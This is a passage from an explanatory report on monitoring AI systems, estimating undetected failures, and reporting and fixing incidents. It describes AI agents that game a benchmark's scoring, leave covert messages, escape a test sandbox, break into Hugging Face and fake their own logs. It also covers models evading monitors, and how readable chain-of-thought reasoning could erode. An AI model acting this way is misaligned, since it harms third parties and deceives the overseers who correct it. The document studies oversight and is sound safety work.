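At 0.1%, the alerts occupy one full-time reviewer, and at 1% they would occupy ten. If requests double to 2 million a month and the monitor stays the same, the company needs a second reviewer.

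The nine payments are worth about $720 at the average of $80, much less than a reviewer's monthly wage, so the monitor costs more than it saves in an ordinary month. The company is paying for warning of a bad month and for evidence about whether its safety claim is still true.

The reviewer will make mistakes too, especially after dismissing a hundred alerts in a row. If the reviewer recognises 90% of the real alerts, the company finds about 8 of the 10 unauthorised payments. If the monitor also examines only 85% of tasks, and failures are no more common in the tasks it skips, the company finds about 7.

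It can be hard to establish how much of a system's activity is monitored, even for the company that runs it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outside researchers, one from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI, largely estimating what share of its agents' activity was monitored. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from the coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached strong models through a general programming interface, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

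The longer it takes to detect a failure, the more damage it does before anyone can respond. Suppose a thief finds a trick that collects $80 every five minutes. The company loses two or three payments if the delay is ten minutes, and 144 payments, or $11,520, if it is twelve hours. A monitor that runs before the company sends a payment could prevent the loss, but holding every flagged payment would make 1,000 honest customers a month wait for a reviewer.

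### Estimating what the monitor missed

The number of alerts is almost useless for estimating the failure rate. If the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.101%, the monitor produces ten more alerts. It would also produce ten more if the number of unauthorised payments doubled and it caught every extra one. Reviewers therefore have to check the alerts before anyone counts failures, and the company still needs to estimate how many failures raised no alert.

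The random sample is meant to provide this, but it works poorly for rare failures. If 9 of 10 unauthorised payments are detected, one remains among about 999,000 unflagged tasks. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of those has a 1% chance of finding it. As with the tests before launch, a clean sample of 10,000 is consistent with up to about 300 failures a month. Lowering that limit to 10 requires a clean sample of about 300,000 tasks. At two minutes each, reading them would take more than 60 people a full month.

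A sample of 10,000 can still reveal a serious gap in what the monitor detects. If a new kind of fraud produces 500 unauthorised payments a month and the monitor detects none of them, the sample should contain about five, and the chance that it contains at least one is over 99%.

Most monitors give each task a suspicion score, which the company can use to sample more efficiently. Suppose it reads 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks that scored just below the alert level and 2,000 of the remaining 989,000. Each failure found in the high-scoring group then represents 5 missed failures, and each one found in the rest represents about 495. If the reviewers find one failure in the high-scoring group and none in the other, the best estimate is 5 missed failures. This depends on the score being informative, because finding no failures in 2,000 low-scoring tasks is still consistent with nearly 1,500 failures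 in that group. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating. A company that selects conversations this way can calculate a failure rate only if it knows how likely each one was to be selected.

Staged failures measure the detection rate more directly. If the company plants 100 fraudulent requests and the monitor catches 90, the true detection rate for requests like those is probably between 82% and 95%, but real thieves may behave differently. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that AISI found a single retired monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful actions, depending on how researchers had prepared the test cases.

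The finance department's month-end audit provides another check. Suppose it compares some of the payments with the delivery records and finds 5 unauthorised ones, 4 of which the monitor had already flagged. That suggests the monitor catches 80% of unauthorised payments and, since it caught 9, that there were about 11 in total. These numbers are very small, and the method assumes that the audit and the monitor don't tend to miss the same payments, but it takes little work and uses evidence from outside the conversation.

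### Written reasoning and how it could stop being useful

The detection rate depends on the monitored system as well as the monitor, though all these calculations attribute it only to the monitor. A developer can therefore change it by changing the model. Researchers have worried most about written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

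*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from universities, research institutes and several competing AI companies, explains why this works. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which passes information through a fixed series of layers for each piece of text it produces. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. People can usually follow the text because models learn to write from human language.

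Models also tend to write down reasoning when they don't need to, and some have written things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues think this habit is less dependable than the need to reason in writing, because a model could lose it. Even the need doesn't guarantee that harmful reasoning will be visible, since some harmful actions take little thought, and a model could write down harmless reasoning while doing the rest internally.

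The paper gives several ways in which developers could lose this evidence:

- They could train models much longer on whether the final answer is right, which gives the models no reason to keep their reasoning readable.
- They could reward reasoning that looks good, so that it reflects less accurately how the model reached its decision.
- They could reward only the final answer for looking good, which can still affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
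- They could adopt new designs that carry out long reasoning internally, without text.

Korbak and colleagues accept that training on the reasoning itself might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer could go back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends making monitorability a key metric in such decisions.

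### What AISI measured

The first results were fairly reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's account, found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not materially reduce how monitorable they were. Another OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they knew it was being monitored. In May 2026, however, *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without intervention.

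AISI then tracked those foundations in its tests of new models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these foundations were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main measurements.

One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the fewer harmful tasks will require it to do so.

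AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result does not measure how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use.

In a third test, models tried to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the environment with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model from a developer that AISI did not name. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it got out undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its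 safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

These tests are artificial, and none measures how many real failures go undetected. The evidence that models are becoming less monitorable is still fairly convincing, because developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

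### Keeping a system monitorable

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Suppose the refund company's new model halves unauthorised payments from 10 to 5 a month, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. Detected payments fall from 9 to 3, so the agent looks three times as safe when it is only twice as safe. Undetected payments rise from 1 to 2.

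The company should therefore require each new version to be monitorable, just as it requires the payment cap. It could add an assumption to its safety claim, such as that the monitor catches at least 90% of staged failures, and retest it whenever the model changes. Meeting the requirement may cost money. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's capability and be easier to monitor, but needs more computing power overall.

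*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. This requirement is too strict for the refund agent, which has one dangerous tool and leaves a record of every payment, so its written reasoning is useful but replaceable. It is much more reasonable for a coding agent with broad access to a company's systems. Such an agent can do harm in so many ways that its reasoning may be the only early evidence of what it is trying to do.

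### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

A monitoring system can also produce figures for the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users showed signs of a mental health crisis and how much better a new version of the model responded. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation and what a good response contains, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides to assess real conversations.

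| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages | Fall in poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. About 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users would show explicit signs. The falls are relative to the August 2025 version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October.

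The first two columns of figures describe users rather than bad responses by ChatGPT, since any large population includes people in crisis. OpenAI published the relative fall in bad responses but not the rate itself. A 65% fall would leave 35,000 poor responses per million messages about suicide if 10% of responses were poor before the update, but 3,500 if only 1% were. OpenAI also published scores on deliberately difficult conversations, which rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, but it warns that the error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary use.

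OpenAI also used the same guides to train and measure the model, so part of the improvement could reflect a model that had learned the guides. Clinicians provided a partly separate check. They rated more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the model than from GPT-4o, an older one. Their ratings agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so they clearly shared a standard. But "undesirable" is a much less settled category than "unauthorised payment".

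False alarms could also distort the prevalence figures. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 really shows signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that finds 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others would produce an estimate almost twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

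Outsiders have since tested whether signs of crisis lead to an alert. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and promised that it would notify parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. If alerts worked half the time and independently on each account, a dozen misses in a row would happen about once in 4,000 tries. A single fault affecting all new accounts could also explain the misses, so the test doesn't give a detection rate for established accounts. It also doesn't contradict the 2025 figures, which were about ChatGPT's responses. It does show that a company can recognise distress in its statistics and still fail to alert anyone who could help.

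OpenAI does not appear to have published newer prevalence figures. It reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so nobody can turn the count into a rate. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be much more informative if it included the number of conversations examined, the false-alarm rate and the rate of poor responses.

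### Privacy and data that nobody keeps

Monitoring reduces the privacy of the people it observes. To find 9 unauthorised payments, the refund company's staff read the conversations of about 1,000 customers who did nothing wrong, and the random sample adds 10,000 more. The same proportion of false alarms in a chatbot's conversations about suicide would expose material that is far more sensitive. A lower false-alarm rate therefore protects privacy as well as saving wages.

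The company can remove names, restrict who may read flagged tasks and delete records after a fixed period, but each measure also removes some evidence. For instance, if tasks from the same account are not linked, nobody can notice that one person has reported ten missing parcels.

Some business customers require an AI provider to keep none of their data. The provider can still check each request automatically as it comes in and store only the totals. But then nobody can reread a flagged conversation to see whether the alert was right, recount old failures under a better definition, or replay the conversations with the next model. OpenAI's deployment simulations left out business customers, so the resulting forecasts may not apply to those customers. Any company that publishes a failure rate should say what share of use it covers, because the customers who insist on the most privacy may also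 have the most sensitive uses.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained network, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues explain that people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight. The developer can't count the model's failures, and often can't count its users. Bengio and colleagues also report that people have altered many open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making sexual images of children with AI.

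Operators can still monitor their own copies and, unlike customers of a closed model, can examine the model's internal activity. *Rogue AI Agents* describes probes that predicted whether a tool call was risky with 90.3% accuracy on one open-weight model, GPT-OSS 20B. Such a probe could be a useful check that takes little compute, but not a complete monitor. If it wrongly flagged even 5% of harmless tasks, the refund company would have 50,000 false alerts a month.

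Nobody can combine all these operators' results centrally, because nobody knows who all the operators are, and those who misuse a model won't volunteer their results. Researchers have to work from harms that reach the police, hospitals or hotlines, usually without knowing how many people used the model or which version they ran. The developer of an open-weight model can make a testable safety claim about a service it runs itself, but not about everything other people do with the weights.

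## Reporting and investigating incidents

Monitoring shows the refund company only what its own records contain. Suppose a customer complains that the refund for her lamp went to a bank account she doesn't recognize. The payment tool should have refused the account but didn't, and the monitor raised no alert because the conversation looked normal. The company learns of the failure only from her complaint.

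According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of several AI failures in 2026 from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements. Several places already had reporting laws, but these cases did not come to light through them.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), however, counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

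### From a complaint to a lesson

The refund company has seven things to do about the lamp.

1. Notice the failure. The clerk who reads the complaint has to recognise it as a possible safety problem and know whom to tell. If the clerk just sends the customer a second refund, nobody else will hear of it.
2. Preserve the records. The company needs the conversation, the tool calls, the ledger as it stood at the time, and the exact versions of the model and the payment tool. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and she complains on day 40, most of the evidence has gone.
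3. Attribute the event to a system. The agent, the warehouse program and the clerks can all issue refunds. A log that records only "refund service" won't show which of them paid.
4. Classify its severity. A lost $60 is minor, but a payment tool that accepts any account is serious, because every thief could use it. The company should record both the harm done and the worst harm that the same fault could plausibly do.
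5. Report it. The customer and the banks come first, then any authority that the law names. An early report should say what the company doesn't know yet.
6. Investigate. Staff find out why the tool accepted the account and why the monitor missed it, then search old payments for the same fault.
7. Share the lesson. If 200 shops use the same payment tool, the other 199 need to hear about it.

Repairing the fault is a separate job. The company can do all seven steps for one complaint in a few days, but the work is much harder when the system has thousands of agents and the victim is another company.

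### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave each other messages, and got onto the internet. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

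The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test. They advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
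| 7 July | The tests resume with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert reveals other agent activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
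| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

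OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in nine days after it began and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents behaving this way. Staff were investigating an alert about separate activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the same outside account in its own investigation.

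OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It also says some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff appear to have treated the early July compromise only as a security hole to patch, when it was also evidence about what the agents would do next. This was a mistake in classifying severity, which a more sensitive monitor would not have corrected.

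Early accounts of an incident often need correcting. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later revised its account of the attack's length, the affected datasets and the role of third parties. This is a reason to publish corrections openly rather than to delay the first notice.

### What outsiders could find out

Hugging Face investigated its own systems, and OpenAI hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

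The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether they had seen most of the activity, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

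Their work also changed the explanation for the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had written that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could pass off the answers as honestly earned. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as these findings, still describes the attack as an attempt to get solutions. This matters for the remedy because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have them.

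The investigators also could not run the research model. Some agents had experimented with faking the record of their own actions, and the investigators found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse them. They spot-checked its work and found errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

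OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, although the investigators could say whether a removal mattered. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it knew in May and why it carried on. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also does not include the exact instructions it gave the agents.

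Even so, the investigators had unusually good access. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data, after which they substantially revised their findings. A shorter inquiry would have produced a less accurate report, and OpenAI had no obligation to allow even a short one.

### Who must report what

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, which New York defines as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) gives California's definition of a reportable incident, and *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives New York's. The European Union's AI Act sets its reporting duties, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI adds deadlines for signatories.

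| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, that causes death or injury; dangerous deception by a model outside a test | Much the same, including catastrophic harm and loss of control that causes death or injury | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; major disruption of infrastructure; under the code, serious security breaches |
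| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| By when | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | The state's new AI office, DIGIT; for imminent danger, law enforcement or a public safety agency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
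| What is published | An anonymised annual summary, but not the reports | Annual reports on AI safety risks, but not the incident reports | No general duty to publish incident reports |

Mission Local reports that at a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the category for dangerous deception covers only behaviour outside a test. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill before passing it, in part by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's law would probably not have applied either, because it also mainly covers death, injury or catastrophe. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI.

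Shorter deadlines would not have helped. In both states, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened. OpenAI announced its role one day after making the connection, within even New York's 72 hours. A deadline that starts at discovery does not cover the nine days before OpenAI made the connection, or the warnings in May and June.

The states also do little to share what they learn. According to the statute's text at CounselStack, SB 53 lets California send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list other developers as recipients. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies may have trade secrets removed even from what lawmakers see. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027.

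*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The developers have their own agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found little information about how they use it.

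### What GovAI would change

GovAI published seven recommendations for the US states and the EU in September 2026. For each recommendation, the right-hand column gives a gap seen in that summer's incidents that it might have closed.

| Recommendation | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the warnings in May and June |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face attack began in a test |
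| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose to admit investigators and could limit their scope |
| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it, but not whose |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Most transcripts lacked small parts of the agents' activity |
| Test "safe harbour" rules, which limit penalties for early and candid reports | OpenAI did not disclose a separate incident on a German wiki until outsiders found it |
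| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI published its plans and lessons by choice |

Whether near misses should be reported is the most contested question. The argument for reporting them is that they share causes with disasters and happen more often. If one in 20 escapes from a test environment does serious damage, a regulator that hears only about the damaging ones learns from one event instead of 20. The ferry company behind the Zeebrugge disaster had such a warning beforehand, when a sister ship sailed with its bow doors open and arrived safely.

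There are practical objections to a broad reporting rule. Almost any error "could have caused harm". If the refund company's payment tool blocks 400 oversized refunds a month, the company would have to file 4,800 reports a year about one fairly harmless system. An office that receives thousands of such reports may overlook an important one. If detailed reports leak, attackers can learn from them where the weaknesses are. A duty to report every problem found also gives developers a reason to look less hard, because a developer that never reviews its old tests has nothing to report.

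These objections apply more to a broad reporting duty than to a narrow one. A law could require reports when an agent leaves its permitted environment, uses credentials it wasn't given, or tampers with its own records, even if no one is hurt. These events are fairly easy to define and should be rare enough to investigate. The law would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents won't have any to report. Less serious incidents could be reported voluntarily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar combination of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

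### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has the best-known voluntary channel for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can fine people or suspend their licences.

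NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to the database, and they send the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA hears about the same event from someone else and finds a violation, the reporter can produce the slip and avoid the fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional and involved no accident or crime, and if the reporter filed within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves to punish people, except for reports about accidents or crimes.

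The pilot therefore benefits from reporting, and reports to an agency that cannot punish. Analysts can then look for recurring causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation's system for classifying human errors as an example of how such data lead to corrective action.

Few of these conditions exist in AI. In California and New York, reports go to state offices, with no neutral body between the developer and the government that enforces the law. The reports also come mainly from companies, which have customers and share prices to protect, whereas the aviation system takes reports from the person who made the mistake. A regulator can't offer to spare an AI engineer's licence, because engineers don't have one, and they usually have more to fear from their employer. Even if a neutral body promised to keep an engineer's name secret, the facts in the report could identify them,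 because only a few people at an AI company may know about an incident.

Incidents involving AI agents also have fewer witnesses than those in aviation. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway usually finds out, but an agent could do something equally dangerous without anyone seeing it, and may have a reason to hide what it did. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that training by reward gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. However, developers can keep a far more complete record of an agent than any airline has of a pilot's thinking. The METR and Redwood investigation depended on such records, so GovAI's recommendation on preserving data deserves more attention than it is likely to get.

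### Voluntary reports and the systems they miss

OpenAI has started to publish incidents that the law doesn't cover, after outsiders discovered another episode. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and acknowledged that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case did not clearly fit the EU code's categories of security breach or serious harm.

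On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in ways it did not intend. The framework came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues.

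The framework is broader than the state laws in one useful way, because a case can qualify without anyone being hurt. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can change the rules, and its competitors need not follow them. Readers can also tell little from the six published cases about how many the company left out. The framework would be easier to trust if an outsider could review the unpublished cases and confirm that OpenAI had applied its own criteria.

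In a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang think that reporting by leading developers misses too much of the problem. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that open-weight models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law whose scope depends on the computing power used in training may exclude such models.

They would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. Reporting would cover the whole supply chain, from developers to the businesses that deploy agents, with independent channels, common standards and rules on conflicts of interest. This fits the idea that safety belongs to the whole system. For example, a hospital that runs a modified open model knows about failures that the model's developer doesn't.

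Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026, so a duty on every operator to report incidents would be impossible to enforce. It would be more realistic to start with operators in fields that already report accidents, such as hospitals, and give everyone else a simple form. California and New York both provide a way for the public to report incidents, but only critical ones involving frontier models.

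### When the count goes up

The number of incidents that reaches a database is roughly

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose a kind of agent handles 10 million tasks in one year and causes 10 incidents per million tasks, or 100 in all. People notice half of the incidents and report 40% of those, so 20 reach an incident database. The next year, use doubles and the incident rate halves, so there are again 100 incidents. This time people notice 80% and report 75% of those, so 60 reach the database. The number of reported incidents has tripled, although the total number of incidents is the same and the rate per task has halved.

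A more thorough search can suddenly raise the number of known incidents even if no new ones have occurred. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which its models had reached the real systems of other organisations. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that a faulty setup had left a route to the internet open. Because Anthropic also published how many runs it had searched, readers can calculate a rate of about 4 affected runs per 100,000. If Anthropic repeated the same search on new tests every few months, it could see whether the problem was getting better, provided that the mix of tests stayed similar.

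Most databases have no such denominator. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that searched conversations posted on X and found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour. The number of cases grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so growing interest probably doesn't explain all of the rise. Growing use of agents could still explain much of it.

The choice of cases also distorts the proportions within a database. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both went beyond its task and used some form of deception. People are more likely to write up a case in which an agent hid something, so the share among all such incidents may be lower. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since the company with the most entries may simply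 have the best monitoring or the most candid staff.

A single well-documented case can still prove that a failure is possible, and several similar cases may suggest a shared cause. Developers can also use past incidents as test cases. OpenAI ran its products' automatic review system on transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The system had not been running during the original tests.

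## Fixing a failure and checking the fix

The refund company has traced the complaint about the lamp to its payment tool, which accepts any account if the card that paid for the order has expired. It now has to stop the losses, repair the tool and show that the repair works. Its response time runs from the start of the failure until somebody has checked the fix.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a thief discovers the fault at 9 a.m. on a Monday and collects $80 every five minutes.

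| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A clerk recognises a customer's complaint as a safety problem | 24 hours | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Contain | The manager suspends all payments by the agent | 2 hours | Tuesday, 11 a.m. |
| Repair | Engineers find the faulty check and rewrite it | 22 hours | Wednesday, 9 a.m. |
| Verify | Testers try the new version on old and new cases | 48 hours | Friday, 9 a.m. |
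| Restore | The company switches payments back on in steps | 24 hours | Saturday, 9 a.m. |

The response time was four days, but the thief collected money only for the first 26 hours, receiving 312 payments worth $24,960. A faster repair would not have reduced that loss, but detecting the fault in one hour instead of 24 would have cut it to 36 payments.

Once the manager suspends payments, honest customers have to wait. The agent handles about 33,000 requests a day, so the suspension delays some 30,000 customers while the engineers look for the cause. When they find that the fault affects only expired cards, the company can limit the hold to orders that use them. If those orders make up 1% of the total, about 330 customers a day have to wait during the tests.

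Detection can take far longer than a day. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test in January. The company's first search for such incidents had missed the records of this one.

### Choosing a repair

Suspending payments is one of several repairs the company can make. The times in the table are rough and assume the company has prepared for each repair in advance.

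| Repair | Speed | Side effects | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Minutes | The system can't do that part of its job | Well, if something outside the model enforces it |
| Add a filter | Hours to weeks | Blocks some harmless actions | Until somebody, or the model, finds a way round it |
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Can alter behaviour in other situations | Unevenly, because the model may misread or lose track of them |
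| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Loses improvements and brings back old faults | Well against faults that the update introduced |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Can cause new failures anywhere | Sometimes broadly, sometimes only on cases like those in training |

Removing a permission is the simplest of these fixes. Anthropic believes its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests would not have happened if the test environments had lacked internet access, as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's own computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, as a result of a security effort that began in April 2026. Those tests, however, ran in an outside partner's environment.

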